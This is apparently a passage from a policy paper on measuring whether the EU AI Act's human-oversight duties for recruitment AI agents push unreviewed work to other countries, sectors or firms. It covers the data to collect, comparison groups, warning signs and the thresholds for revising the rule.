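To have a full year of figures before the AI Act's oversight duties reach recruitment, regulators would have to start collecting them in December 2026. For a sample of firms, including some that the rule does not cover, they would need:

- the number of decisions each agent makes, the share that people review and the time they spend
- the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch, to estimate r1
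- the countries where the deployer, its clients and the affected people are, and any work it passes to sister companies or contractors, to estimate L
- the agents that firms switch off, and who or what does the work afterwards, to estimate a
- the results of audits and the incidents reported where displaced work goes, to estimate r2

The last item will be the hardest to obtain, because few countries collect incident reports reliably. Until they do, an analyst should repeat the calculation with several values of r2, such as 1, 1.5 and 3. Firms may also hide poor results if they expect fines. A national statistics office could collect the data and promise to publish only totals, so inspectors would have to gather their own evidence.

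*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public register that links AI agents' actions to known people, with countries recognising each other's entries. The register would help researchers follow an agent's work from one company or country to another, though operators who wanted to avoid oversight would have a reason not to register.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends simulating a rule before it takes effect and treating it as a hypothesis to test and revise. For an oversight rule, the simulation could assign different compliance and moving costs to 1,000 simulated firms and apply the exit condition to each. Paz offers no data, and the results would be only as accurate as the assumed costs. They could still help researchers decide where to look first, for example if most departures came from firms with a foreign sister company.

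### Comparison groups

The AI Act's two starting dates allow one comparison. From December 2027 to August 2028, its oversight duties will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, but not yet to AI in regulated products, such as machinery. If unreviewed work moves abroad faster for recruitment agents than for machinery agents during those eight months, the rule may be the cause. But the two kinds of agent differ in many other ways, and machinery makers may prepare early.

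Agents that schedule interviews are a closer match for agents that rank applicants, because the same agencies often use both but only ranking is high-risk. Researchers would have to check that firms had not relabelled ranking as scheduling.

A regulator could create a better comparison by assigning agencies to different inspection schedules at random. It might tell 300 agencies that inspectors will test their reviewers every year, and 300 similar agencies that inspectors will visit only after a complaint. Any later difference between the groups in review quality, outsourcing or abandonment would be due to the inspections. This would measure the effect of enforcement, not of the whole rule, since all 600 agencies would have the same duties.

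### Warning signs

| Way out | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other jurisdictions | Contracts move to a foreign sister company shortly before the rule starts, while the clients stay the same | Lower wages or taxes |
| Uncovered sectors and categories | Suppliers remove hiring from their product descriptions, but customers' use does not change | New guidance on classification |
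| Small firms | Decisions per employee rise sharply at firms just below a threshold | Better agents |
| Internal use | Release delays lengthen only for models that the rule covers | A security problem |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | Self-hosting grows faster for high-risk uses than for similar office work | Worries about confidential data |
| Nominal compliance inside the perimeter | Recorded reviews rise, but reviewers catch no more of the inserted errors | Harder test cases |

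One warning sign should lead to an investigation, not a new rule. Displacement becomes the more likely explanation if the same firms show several signs soon after the existing rule takes effect and similar firms it doesn't cover do not.

### Results that should prompt revision

The legislature should decide in advance what results would make it change the rule, because supporters and opponents will interpret the figures differently once they know them. Suppose that after three years the estimates are 0.6 for r1, 20% for L, and 1.5 to 3 for r2. If r2 is 1.5, the break-even L is 44%, and the rule has reduced risk by 22%. If r2 is 3, the break-even L is 17%, and the rule has increased risk by 8%. The priority would then be to audit a sample of the displaced work, because whether the rule has reduced risk depends on how dangerous that work is.

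If reviewers miss most inserted errors, the regulator should improve the review before bringing more firms under it. If L is high but nearly all the displaced work has gone to countries with similar duties, the rule may need no change. If firms are abandoning useful agents that were safe under supervision, the duties are probably too expensive for those uses.

If L exceeds the break-even value throughout the plausible range of r2, the legislature should close the main route by which agents leave, reduce the cost of compliance or repeal the duty for the uses that are leaving. Reviews after one, three and five years would be sensible, because a low figure in the first year may not last, as with Sweden's share tax. If a displaced agent causes serious harm, the legislature should not wait for the next scheduled review.
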